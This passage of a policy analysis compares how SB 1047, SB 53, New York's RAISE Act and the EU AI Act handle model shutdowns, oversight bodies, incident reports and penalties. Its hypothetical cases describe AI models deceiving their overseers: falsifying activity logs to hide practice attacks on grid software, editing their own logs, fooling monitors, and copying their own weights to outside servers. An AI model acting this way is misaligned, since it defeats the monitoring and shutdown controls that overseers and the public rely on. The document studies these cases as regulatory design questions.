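SB 1047 specified that the auditor could see unredacted material, that the public could read a redacted report and that the attorney general could demand the redacted parts. Under a voluntary commitment, a company can negotiate the scope of the audit with the firm it hires, and it can withhold an unfavorable report unless it has agreed to publish it.

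SB 53 could make part of the federal commitment binding, because large frontier developers must follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework says an outside auditor will review its risk assessments every year, and the company cancels the review without changing the framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The attorney general can also act if the company falsely claims that an auditor confirmed its compliance. But SB 53 doesn't require any company to put the commitment in its framework, and a company that leaves it out can still drop its auditor later.

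## Shutdown requirements and the power to stop a model

SB 1047 would have required developers and large data centres to be able to switch a model off, and would have let a court order a company to stop. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain neither provision, although the governors of California and New York began considering an AI "kill switch" in September 2026.

### What a full shutdown would have stopped

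SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as halting the training of a covered model, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and every derivative the developer controlled. Before it began training, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", but the bill didn't set a specific time limit.

SB 1047 left the decision to shut down a model with its developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. If a company wrote that it would shut down a model if it copied its own weights to an outside server, the company would have had to do so. A company could have set a much higher threshold, but a court might then have decided that a careful developer would have acted sooner.

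The developer also had to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to balance its grid, and other copies of the model start breaking into banks. The developer could stop those copies at once and give the electricity company an hour to switch to manual control. The bill mentions shutting down "particular" derivatives, which suggests that it allowed partial shutdowns like this, even though the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

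The mistake in SB 1047's definition of derivatives also affects the shutdown requirement. Customers often pay a developer a few thousand dollars to fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. Read literally, the definition excludes many of these cheap fine-tuned copies, so a "full" shutdown could have left them running, though a court would probably have avoided that result.

No clause required a developer to rehearse a shutdown. The closest requirements were that it re-evaluate its "capabilities" and safeguards every year and undergo a yearly audit.

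### Copies that no developer controls

The words "controlled by a developer" matter most for open-weight models. Supporters of open models feared that early drafts would make developers responsible for switching off copies on strangers' computers. Developers cannot do that, so the duty would in effect have banned open releases of covered models. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded in 2024 with amendments limiting the duty to models the developer controls. The final text puts the same limit on the duties to secure derivatives and report incidents involving them. It also reserves a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community.

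The release ban has no such limit, so a developer would have had to judge the risk of every future copy before publishing a model's weights.

Developers also have no control over stolen weights or a model that has copied itself to someone else's server. A full shutdown under SB 1047 would not have reached a copy that had already escaped, though many people imagine a kill switch as a defence against a runaway model.

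The bill doesn't define "control", so how it applies to some commercial arrangements is unclear. A developer probably controls a copy of its model hosted by a cloud company if the contract lets the developer withdraw it at any time, but probably not if the cloud company has bought a permanent licence.

### Data centres and their largest customers

SB 1047's checks on the customers of large computing clusters applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator needed written procedures to:

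- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- check this information again before each repeated use
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and the times
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models

The operator had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request.

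The bill doesn't specify the period over which an operator should count a customer's computing. At the 4×10^14 useful operations per second assumed earlier for each chip, a customer with 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, while a customer with 1,000 chips would take about eight years. The first customer clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the second does. A developer could also have split its training between two operators so that neither supplied enough computing to trigger the checks.

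The cut-off partly makes up for the developer's inability to stop open-weight copies, because it covers any model a large customer runs, even one the customer downloaded. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a gang using a downloaded model on a few dozen rented chips would never have reached the threshold.

SB 1047 doesn't specify when a data centre operator must use the cut-off. It also doesn't require the operator to consider the effects on critical infrastructure, although the operator may know even less than the developer about who depends on a model.

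### What could stop a model under each text

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer must be able to shut its models down** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Data centres must be able to cut off large customers** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Attorney general can seek an injunction under the text to stop a model** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **State agency can order a shutdown itself** | No | No | No | No |
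| **Developer must register to operate** | No | No | No | Yes, if large |

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought an injunction for any violation, including an unreasonably risky release that had not yet hurt anyone. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day in a clear emergency, but might need weeks to decide if the developer's and the state's experts disagreed about the risk.

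RAISE as passed also combined a release ban with injunctions, but it didn't require developers to build a way to comply with an injunction quickly. A company that had deployed a model across many data centres and products might have needed days to find every copy.

Under SB 53 and RAISE as amended, a large developer's framework may well include a promise to shut a model down in some circumstances, and the developer must then keep that promise. If it doesn't, the model may still be running while the attorney general sues for a penalty.

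Gluck's January 2026 chart lists "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies in section 1427 of RAISE as amended. The New York State Senate's text of that section provides only for civil penalties. The chart's entry probably comes from RAISE as passed. The chart also attributes the phrase "demonstrable evidence" to the amended version's incident rule, although only the version as passed uses it.

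S8828 preserves existing remedies, so New York's attorney general might still get an injunction under the state's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. That could cover a developer that kept ignoring its own framework. The developer's lawyers would reply that the legislature chose penalties for this violation and removed injunctions on purpose. California is trying a similar approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

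### New York's filing condition

Section 1428 of RAISE as amended requires a disclosure statement, which is the closest thing to a licence in any of the four texts. In principle, a large developer must stop operating its frontier models in New York if it has no current statement on file or hasn't paid its share of DIGIT's costs.

In practice, the condition is weak. DIGIT has no express power to reject a complete statement, or to revoke one because a model is dangerous. If a company operates without filing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and collect any unpaid share of costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general could seek a larger penalty, up to $1 million for a first violation, by arguing that the company had failed to transmit a required document, but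 neither penalty would require the company to shut down a model.

### The governors' kill-switch proposals

Newsom was the first to return to the idea of a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require one, two years after he vetoed a bill that included the requirement.

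Hochul followed three days later, at a press conference on the RAISE Act. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she said the state was exploring "AI kill switches", which would let companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards calls the announcement an about-face because Hochul had weakened the act a year before.

Hochul didn't commit to requiring a kill switch. Newsday's summary says the state may require one, but the article itself, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), says only that the state could "investigate" one. *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) similarly reports that New York "could next consider" kill switches. A firmer plan may come in January, in Hochul's annual address to the legislature. She has announced that AI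 regulation will be a key topic (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

In November, California officials went further, recommending that developers be required to show they can shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. The order would be a last resort if a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

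This power would be stronger than any in SB 1047, under which the state would have had to persuade a judge, and closer to the European Union's power to restrict or recall a model. It would need a new statute, which legislators can't propose until they return on 7 December.

### Could DIGIT require a kill switch by regulation?

Edwards writes that DIGIT can propose laws and regulations to improve AI safety. It can recommend any law, but under section 1429 of RAISE as amended, its own rules can only implement the existing article, which requires no shutdown capability, or add reporting and publication requirements, including for "sharing plans and protocols".

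So DIGIT could probably require large developers to disclose whether they can shut a model down, how long that would take and when they last tested the procedure. It might also put these questions in the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A developer that refused to answer would then have no valid filing and could not lawfully operate in New York, but one that truthfully said it had no shutdown procedure would have complied.

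A rule requiring developers to build a kill switch would be much more vulnerable in court. New York's judges don't let an agency make major policy choices that the legislature has left open. For this reason, the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks in 2014. A developer could point out that the legislature replaced a law that banned unsafe releases with one based on disclosure, and that neither version required a shutdown capability.

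DIGIT's best argument would be that developers must describe "in detail" how they respond to critical safety incidents, and that a response to a loss of control is incomplete without a way to stop the model. That could support a rule on what a framework must discuss, but not obviously one on what a developer must build. It also gives DIGIT no authority to order a shutdown, so Hochul needs the legislature to grant that power.

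### Practical objections

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, argues that authorising a shutdown is easier than establishing what evidence justifies it, who may decide and whether the procedure works. SB 1047 partly addressed this by making each developer write down its conditions for a shutdown in advance. Its weakness was that it did not require a rehearsal. California's new proposal would require one if "demonstrate" means a real test.

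A shutdown could also do serious damage. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $55 million for each day its models were off, and its customers might lose much more. That is still a reasonable price if the alternative is a 10% chance of a $1 billion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. But if a hospital or power company relies on the model, a sudden shutdown may cause deaths. A shutdown doesn't have to be all or nothing, though. A federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, according to Spangler. A developer could also move essential customers to an older model first.

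A harder problem is that a developer won't shut down a model to stop an attack it hasn't noticed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been running on models OpenAI still controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped them. But Hugging Face ended the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. A shutdown rule would have done little in that case without better monitoring.

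A governor might also misuse the power by acting on a false alarm or threatening a company for political reasons. Requiring a court order reduces that risk but takes time. A legislature could let the state order a shutdown that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

Finally, a shutdown order from one state may not stop a model elsewhere. Hochul said in September that "states cannot solve this problem alone" (WLEA, *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I*, 2026). If New York ordered a company to stop a model, the company might block New York users and keep serving everyone else, including people planning attacks on New York. A requirement to build a shutdown capability has more effect outside the state than an order to use it, because a developer that can shut its models down for one state can do it for all of them. California also has more leverage than New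 York, since many of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

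## The bodies that receive reports and write rules

SB 1047 would have created a board of experts to approve detailed rules for frontier developers. SB 53 divides the work among existing California offices. RAISE as passed created no new body and gave no agency the power to write rules, but RAISE as amended creates an office, DIGIT, inside New York's financial regulator.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
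|---|---|---|---|
| **Receives incident reports** | Attorney General | OES | DIGIT |
| **Writes binding rules** | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Nobody, except that OES may accept federal reporting rules | DIGIT |
| **Expertise the law requires** | A relevant background for seven of nine board seats | None | None |
| **Developers pay its costs** | No | No | Yes, if large |
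| **Seeks the main penalties** | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| **Yearly report to the legislature on incidents** | None | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

### The Board of Frontier Models

Under the California Legislature's 2024 bill, the board would have had nine members from January 2026. The governor would have appointed five of them, subject to confirmation by the state Senate:

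- a member of the open-source community
- a member of the AI industry
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members, and the bill sets no qualifications for them.

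The Government Operations Agency, not the board, would have drafted the rules, which would have taken effect only with the board's approval. Besides setting compute thresholds and rules for auditors, the agency would have had to issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. This guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' safety duties. For example, the agency could have advised developers to send any model with a high score on a virology test to outside biologists before release. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, and a court could have used it to decide what reasonable care meant. The guidance was the bill's best answer to the complaint that the duty of care was unclear.

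If the board had rejected the agency's first thresholds, the bill's own thresholds would have stayed in force. The bill doesn't say how many votes approval required.

The bill barred board members from taking instructions from anyone, holding a job incompatible with their duties, or having a financial stake in any organisation that the board regulated. The last rule would have made the industry seat hard to fill. It would have excluded large developers' employees who own shares in their companies, and probably those who only draw a salary, so the member would have had to come from a firm outside the bill's scope. A former employee of a private lab might have had to sell shares that few people are allowed to buy. Read literally, the rule might have excluded someone whose pension fund holds Google stock, though a sensible reading would ignore such small, indirect interests.

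The bill was weaker on political independence. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. A governor could not lawfully have told his five appointees to reject a strict rule, but he could have replaced them with people likely to reject it.

SB 1047 also didn't require the attorney general, who would have received incident reports and compliance statements, to share them with the board or the agency. The board could therefore have voted on a new compute threshold without knowing that a model just below the old one had caused an incident.

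### How California divides the work

Under SB 53, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives and reviews incident reports. Cal OES coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. It runs the reporting portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and members of the public can also use the portal to file reports.

OES has little power over the reports it receives. SB 53 gives it no express right to question a developer, inspect its records or require a fuller report. Its only rulemaking power is to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's.

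The Department of Technology advises the legislature on which models and developers the law should cover, but it can't change the definitions itself. If it recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. SB 1047's agency could have made the same change by regulation, without a new statute.

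The attorney general can sue large developers and receives reports from protected employees. OES learns about incidents and the Department of Technology studies the thresholds, but no office is responsible for combining this information. OES may share incident reports with the attorney general and the Department of Technology, but not the summaries of internal-use risk, which might be more useful to the department in working out which models are dangerous.

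### DIGIT's powers and money

The New York State Senate's S8828 gives more of these jobs to one body, DIGIT, which registers large frontier developers, receives their confidential summaries, reviews incident reports, writes rules and recommends changes to the law. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services.

DIGIT enforces only the registration rules. It can fine a company that doesn't file its disclosure statement or pay its fees, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company hides an incident or breaks its own framework. The sponsor's announcement on the New York State Senate's website overstates DIGIT's role by describing it as an office that will "enforce the law".

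According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT's rules must go through notice and comment, which means that the office publishes a draft and considers the public's responses. New York agencies normally have to allow at least 60 days for this. A rule proposed in December 2026 therefore could not take effect until some weeks after the law does, unless DIGIT used an emergency procedure.

Large frontier developers fund the office by paying "pro rata shares" of its costs. S8828 doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, and the choice matters for the smaller companies. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and 12 companies are registered, ten with $20 billion in revenue and two with just over $500 million. If they pay equal shares, each owes $500,000. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the two smaller companies owe about $15,000 each and the ten larger ones owe about $597,000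 each.

The companies pay for their own regulator, but the risk of a conflict of interest is lower than if they hired their own auditor, because the department sets the fees and a company can't withhold them when it dislikes a decision. New York's banks and insurers already fund the Department of Financial Services in a similar way. The fees also give the office some protection when the state is short of money, although the legislature must still authorise the spending.

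### DIGIT in late 2026

Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. This is good experience for reading corporate filings, but the office will have to look elsewhere for experience in testing frontier models.

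On 10 November, the day DIGIT opened its registration portal, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The frameworks are public, so the centre can start reviewing them at once. Unreleased models will be harder to study because S8828 doesn't require companies to let the centre or DIGIT test them.

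The $55 million is for the centre, not DIGIT. New York doesn't seem to have published a budget or headcount for DIGIT, or any proposed rules. When reporters asked what the state would do to companies that fail to register, a spokesperson declined to give specifics.

Attorney General Letitia James announced her own team on 17 November, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. The unit was still hiring when EconoTimes reported on it. ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, but it will also work on privacy, online scams, chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, and intimate images made with AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit could easily neglect a frontier developer's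 vague framework because, unlike those other problems, it does not produce identifiable victims every week.

ASSET will get information from DIGIT and from a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. James's office publicised the portal in September.

### One incident report in three systems

Suppose a large developer discovers on Monday 7 June 2027 that a model it uses internally has been falsifying its activity logs to hide practice attacks on power-grid software. Nobody has been hurt, but the safety team concludes the same day that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The event is therefore reportable under all three bills.

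| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report due** | 10 June, to the attorney general | 22 June, to OES | 10 June, to DIGIT |
| **Who must review it** | Nobody expressly | OES | DIGIT |
| **Who may ask for more** | Attorney general | Attorney general, through general investigative powers | Attorney general in the same way; DIGIT if it adopts a rule |
| **Who can go to court** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
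| **What the legislature must learn** | Nothing | Anonymised totals in January 2028 | Anonymised totals and any recommended changes in January 2028 |

SB 1047 would have sent reports first to the attorney general, who could have demanded the full safety protocol, compared it with what had happened and asked a judge to order the company to stop using the model. But the attorney general might not have known how to interpret a falsified log. The board's members would have known, but the bill didn't send them the report.

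In California, the report may be only a few sentences long. OES can forward it to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't require this. If the report doesn't explain how the model fooled its monitors, OES can ask the company informally, but the company can decline to answer.

DIGIT must consider sending the report to the attorney general. It can also consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", which would let it demand an explanation of what caused the incident and how it was fixed.

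A developer that reports on time and follows its framework complies with both enacted laws, however alarming the incident. The attorney general could not penalise the developer under either law, and neither OES nor DIGIT could order it to stop using the model.

### What legislators will learn

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, lists the first OES report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. The difference matters for incidents in 2026, but both legislatures would get their first required report on the June 2027 incident at the same time, almost seven months after the developer discovered it. The agencies may pass on information sooner, and probably would in a serious case.

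If OES had reviewed only one incident, California legislators might read that one developer reported one case of deception. They would not know which kind of control had failed, so they would have little to base a new law on.

New York's report can be more helpful because it must also include recommended updates to the act and anything else DIGIT considers relevant to model safety, as long as this doesn't expose trade secrets or endanger the public. For example, DIGIT could explain that models at two unnamed companies had learned to edit their own logs, and recommend that developers keep a second copy out of the models' reach. DIGIT must send the report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior members of two technology committees, so the governor's party can't withhold it.

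A blank or near-blank first report from California could mean that nothing serious happened in 2026, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that developers failed to report. OES could help readers interpret it by stating how many reports it received and how many it decided were outside the law.

### A board, an emergency agency or a financial regulator

An expert board is best suited to updating technical rules. Its members could understand why a compute threshold had stopped working, and splitting the appointments among three authorities would have made it harder for one politician to control every seat. But if the members had worked part-time, the board would have been poorly suited to handling an incident that needed an immediate response. California would also have had only a year to find nine people without conflicts of interest, confirm five of them and approve the first rules.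 Nobody ever served on the board, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

OES is an emergency agency that already works with police, hospitals and utilities, and its cybersecurity centre could warn a power company about an attack within hours. It is therefore a sensible place to report stolen weights or an agent loose on the internet. It is less suited to judging whether a model's deception shows that the model has become more dangerous, because that is a question about machine learning.

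OES told legislators that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. That failure was mostly the fault of the definition legislators wrote. In August, the legislature's privacy chair could not tell whether any company was complying with SB 53, partly because OES receives reports but has no express duty to check compliance.

California may soon need a body to write mandatory safety standards. The Governor's office published next steps towards them in November. Neither OES nor the Department of Technology has the power to write such standards under SB 53, so the legislature would have to give it to one of them or create a board like the one SB 1047 proposed.

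A financial regulator has experience supervising large companies that would rather keep their problems private. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts New York's choice with California's and notes the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets. It also already has a channel for sharing confidential reports with other states, which Narayan proposes to use.

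DIGIT doesn't have the powers behind that reputation, though. The department can send examiners into a bank, read its books and close it. S8828 gives DIGIT no express right to enter a lab, see its test records or refuse its registration. The RAISE Act is part of the state's general business law, so the department probably couldn't use its powers over banks against an AI developer.

### Reading reports and checking them

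DIGIT could handle the paperwork with a small staff. If New York has 12 large developers, DIGIT will receive 48 internal-use summaries a year and have 12 frameworks to read. At 40 hours per document, that is 2,400 hours, or about one and a third full-time employees. Incident reports would add little work under the current definition. Reports from the public could add a lot, but DIGIT can choose which of those to review.

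Checking whether the documents are true takes different skills. The METR and Redwood Research test of OpenAI's monitoring took two researchers three weeks. One such test a year at each of 12 companies would take 72 person-weeks, or about a year and a half of one specialist's time. New York could afford this, but DIGIT has not shown that it can recruit the specialists, and S8828 gives it no clear way to make companies give them access.

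Competition for staff is a problem for OES and DIGIT. Both will be trying to hire from the same small group of people as other states, and AI companies can pay those people far more. StateScoop reports that in a November survey, 75% of state government respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge for their AI work, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey is mostly about how states manage their own use of AI, so it doesn't measure whether OES or DIGIT can do its job.

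Some critics worry that these bodies have too much power. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that RAISE as passed gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk and left legislators little say as safety standards changed. This overstates the attorney general's power, because a judge would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. The amendment also removed that standard, and DIGIT's rules must stay within the act. But giving agencies broad powers does have a drawback, because a governor can change an agency's priorities without a public vote. The heads of OES and the Department of Financial Services both answer to the governor. In both states, voters elect the attorney general separately, which gives enforcement some independence from the governor.

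New York's specialist office is better for supervising developers over the long term, because it has steady funding and can improve the rules as it learns, while California's emergency agency is better for the first hours of an emergency. A state could use both by directing urgent warnings to its emergency agency and everything else to a specialist regulator. SB 1047's board could serve as an adviser in such a system if it could read the incident reports.

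### The proposal for a stronger DIGIT

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill in late October 2026 that would give DIGIT much more power. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the office could limit the computing that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Developers would have to report quarterly how much of their AI research is automated, and report any significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours.

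The bill would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. These would include a well-funded startup with no products, which counts as small under the present revenue test.

It would also require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers to judge claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". This would address DIGIT's main weakness more directly than hiring a few more officials, because the examiners would bring expertise the office lacks.

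The power to limit computing would demand far more of DIGIT. To cap a training run, an official would have to estimate how dangerous an unfinished model might become, and a wrong estimate could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. DIGIT announced its first full-time employee only in September and is not ready to make that decision. It would need the examiners first, because their findings would give it evidence to defend a cap in court.

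New York's two-year legislative session ends in December 2026, so the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when DIGIT begins to administer the first RAISE Act.

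## Penalties and lawsuits: what a violation costs

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two bills that became law, set the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million. SB 1047 would have set it at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and, unlike California and New York, doesn't have to go to court first.

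### The formulas

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of training the model, based on average cloud prices at the time of training, and the penalty for a later violation at 30%. The attorney general could have sought these penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The violation didn't have to cause a critical harm. If a first violation led to a break-in that did $50,000 of damage, the maximum penalty for a model that cost $1 billion to train would still have been $100 million.

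The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and the bill set no maximum for either. A developer could not have used a contract to shift its liability to its customers. A court could also have made a company's affiliates pay if the company had arranged them to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", for example by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money.

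As passed, the RAISE Act capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Under the California Legislature's SB 53, a court can order up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report an incident
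- fails to comply with its own framework

Some duties aren't on this list, such as keeping unredacted documents for five years.

The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), penalises the same four failures by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. DIGIT's separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to a missing disclosure statement and to false information that a company fails to correct. That penalty covers anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

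Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses the Commission information or access to a model. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

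### Penalties compared with revenue

The table gives the highest penalty for a single violation, as a sum and as a share of yearly revenue. For the two versions of RAISE, it uses the maximum for a violation after the first. The euro figure assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro.

| Company's revenue | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | RAISE as passed | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$500 million** | $1 million (0.2%) | $3 million (0.6%) | $30 million (6%) | €15 million, or $17 million (3.5%) |
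| **$20 billion** | $1 million (0.005%) | $3 million (0.015%) | $30 million (0.15%) | $600 million (3%) |
| **$100 billion** | $1 million (0.001%) | $3 million (0.003%) | $30 million (0.03%) | $3 billion (3%) |

The fixed penalties are hardest on the smallest companies. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty under RAISE as passed was higher than the EU's, but for a company with $100 billion, the EU's maximum is 100 times as high.

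SB 1047 ties its maximum penalty to the cost of training the model rather than to the company's revenue. For the $139 million training run estimated earlier, the maximum is $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one. For a $1 billion run, the maximums are $100 million and $300 million. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, $300 million is 1.5% of revenue, half the EU's maximum fine.

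The maximum EU fine depends on revenue from the previous financial year, so 2025 revenue determines the maximum in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published its 2025 revenue. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are press estimates, and both companies have grown since.

| | Revenue in 2025 | EU maximum | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | About $5 billion | $150 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
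| **OpenAI** | About $13 billion | $390 million | 40 minutes |
| **Alphabet** | About $403 billion | $12 billion | 78 seconds |

### How many violations?

The American maximum penalties apply per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a lab's framework promises 20 tests before each release, but the lab releases five models in a year and runs only five tests on each. A court might count five violations, one for each release, or 75, one for each skipped test.

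If each of the five releases is one violation, the maximum penalty is $5 million under SB 53 and $13 million under RAISE as amended ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four). If each of the 75 skipped tests is a violation, the maximums rise to $75 million and $223 million. Neither law specifies which count applies. A court would probably resist the higher count, because it would penalize a lab more for listing its tests separately than for promising "a suite of tests".

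New York's law also leaves open what makes a violation "subsequent". It could mean any violation after the first, or only one that the company commits after a court has penalised it. On the second reading, all five releases would count as first violations if the attorney general sued over them together, and the maximum would fall from $13 million to $5 million.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

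p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it has to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Take the careful lab from the earlier example, which promised four weeks of testing and ran one. Say it has $20 billion in revenue, its model cost $1 billion to train, and releasing the model three weeks early earns it an extra $50 million. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be to make the early release unprofitable, assuming the court orders the maximum for a first violation.

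| | Maximum penalty | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | $1 million | None is high enough |
| **RAISE as amended** | $1 million | None is high enough |
| **RAISE as passed** | $10 million | None is high enough |
| **SB 1047** | $100 million if the violation causes harm, otherwise nothing | Over 50% |
| **EU** | $600 million | Over 8.3% |

Under the first three texts, the early release is profitable even if the lab is certain to pay. SB 1047's maximum penalty is large enough in principle, but the lab would pay it only if the violation caused harm. If one early release in 100 causes harm, the chance of paying is at most 1%, and the expected penalty is at most $1 million, compared with a $50 million gain. SB 1047 would have had to rely on injunctions and audits to stop violations that were dangerous but hadn't yet hurt anyone.

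SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is large enough to make a company file its documents, though far too small to influence when it releases a valuable model. If a quarterly summary for OES costs $20,000 in staff time to prepare, even a 5% chance of the maximum penalty makes skipping the summary more expensive than preparing it, because the expected penalty is $50,000.

### Would reputation do the job?

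One reply is that companies fear bad publicity and lawsuits much more than the penalty itself. If R is the value of the customers, investors and staff a company would lose, the condition becomes

p × (F + R) > G.

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a finding that it broke its safety promises would cut its value by 0.1%. R is then $500 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $50.1 million, which just exceeds the careful lab's gain. The $1 million penalty accounts for only $100,000 of that. On this view, the purpose of SB 53's penalty clause is to produce an official finding, and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

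This is a fair point about public promises, but it is weaker for confidential duties, because customers can't react to an internal-use summary they will never see. Investors may also take a small penalty as a sign that the violation was minor. R depends on competition too, since a customer who distrusts one lab may not find a better one if every major lab has had similar incidents.

The weakness of damages is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm to the public is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Insurance would normally help cover the difference, and insurers would demand precautions in return. But in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the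 Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). For the disasters these laws are about, the threat of damages is therefore a weak substitute for rules that apply beforehand.

### Developers that neither law can fine

Smaller frontier developers have basic duties under SB 53 and RAISE as amended, but the penalty clauses name only large ones.

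The startup from the earlier comparison has $20 million in revenue and a model that cost $278 million to train. Suppose the model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, and the startup doesn't report this and announces that its tests found no serious risks. It has broken SB 53 and the RAISE Act twice each, but neither law's penalty clause applies. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $27.8 million, more than the startup's yearly revenue, if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

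Only SB 53's whistleblower chapter has direct consequences for the startup. It covers all frontier developers and lets a safety employee sue if they lose their job for reporting the deception.

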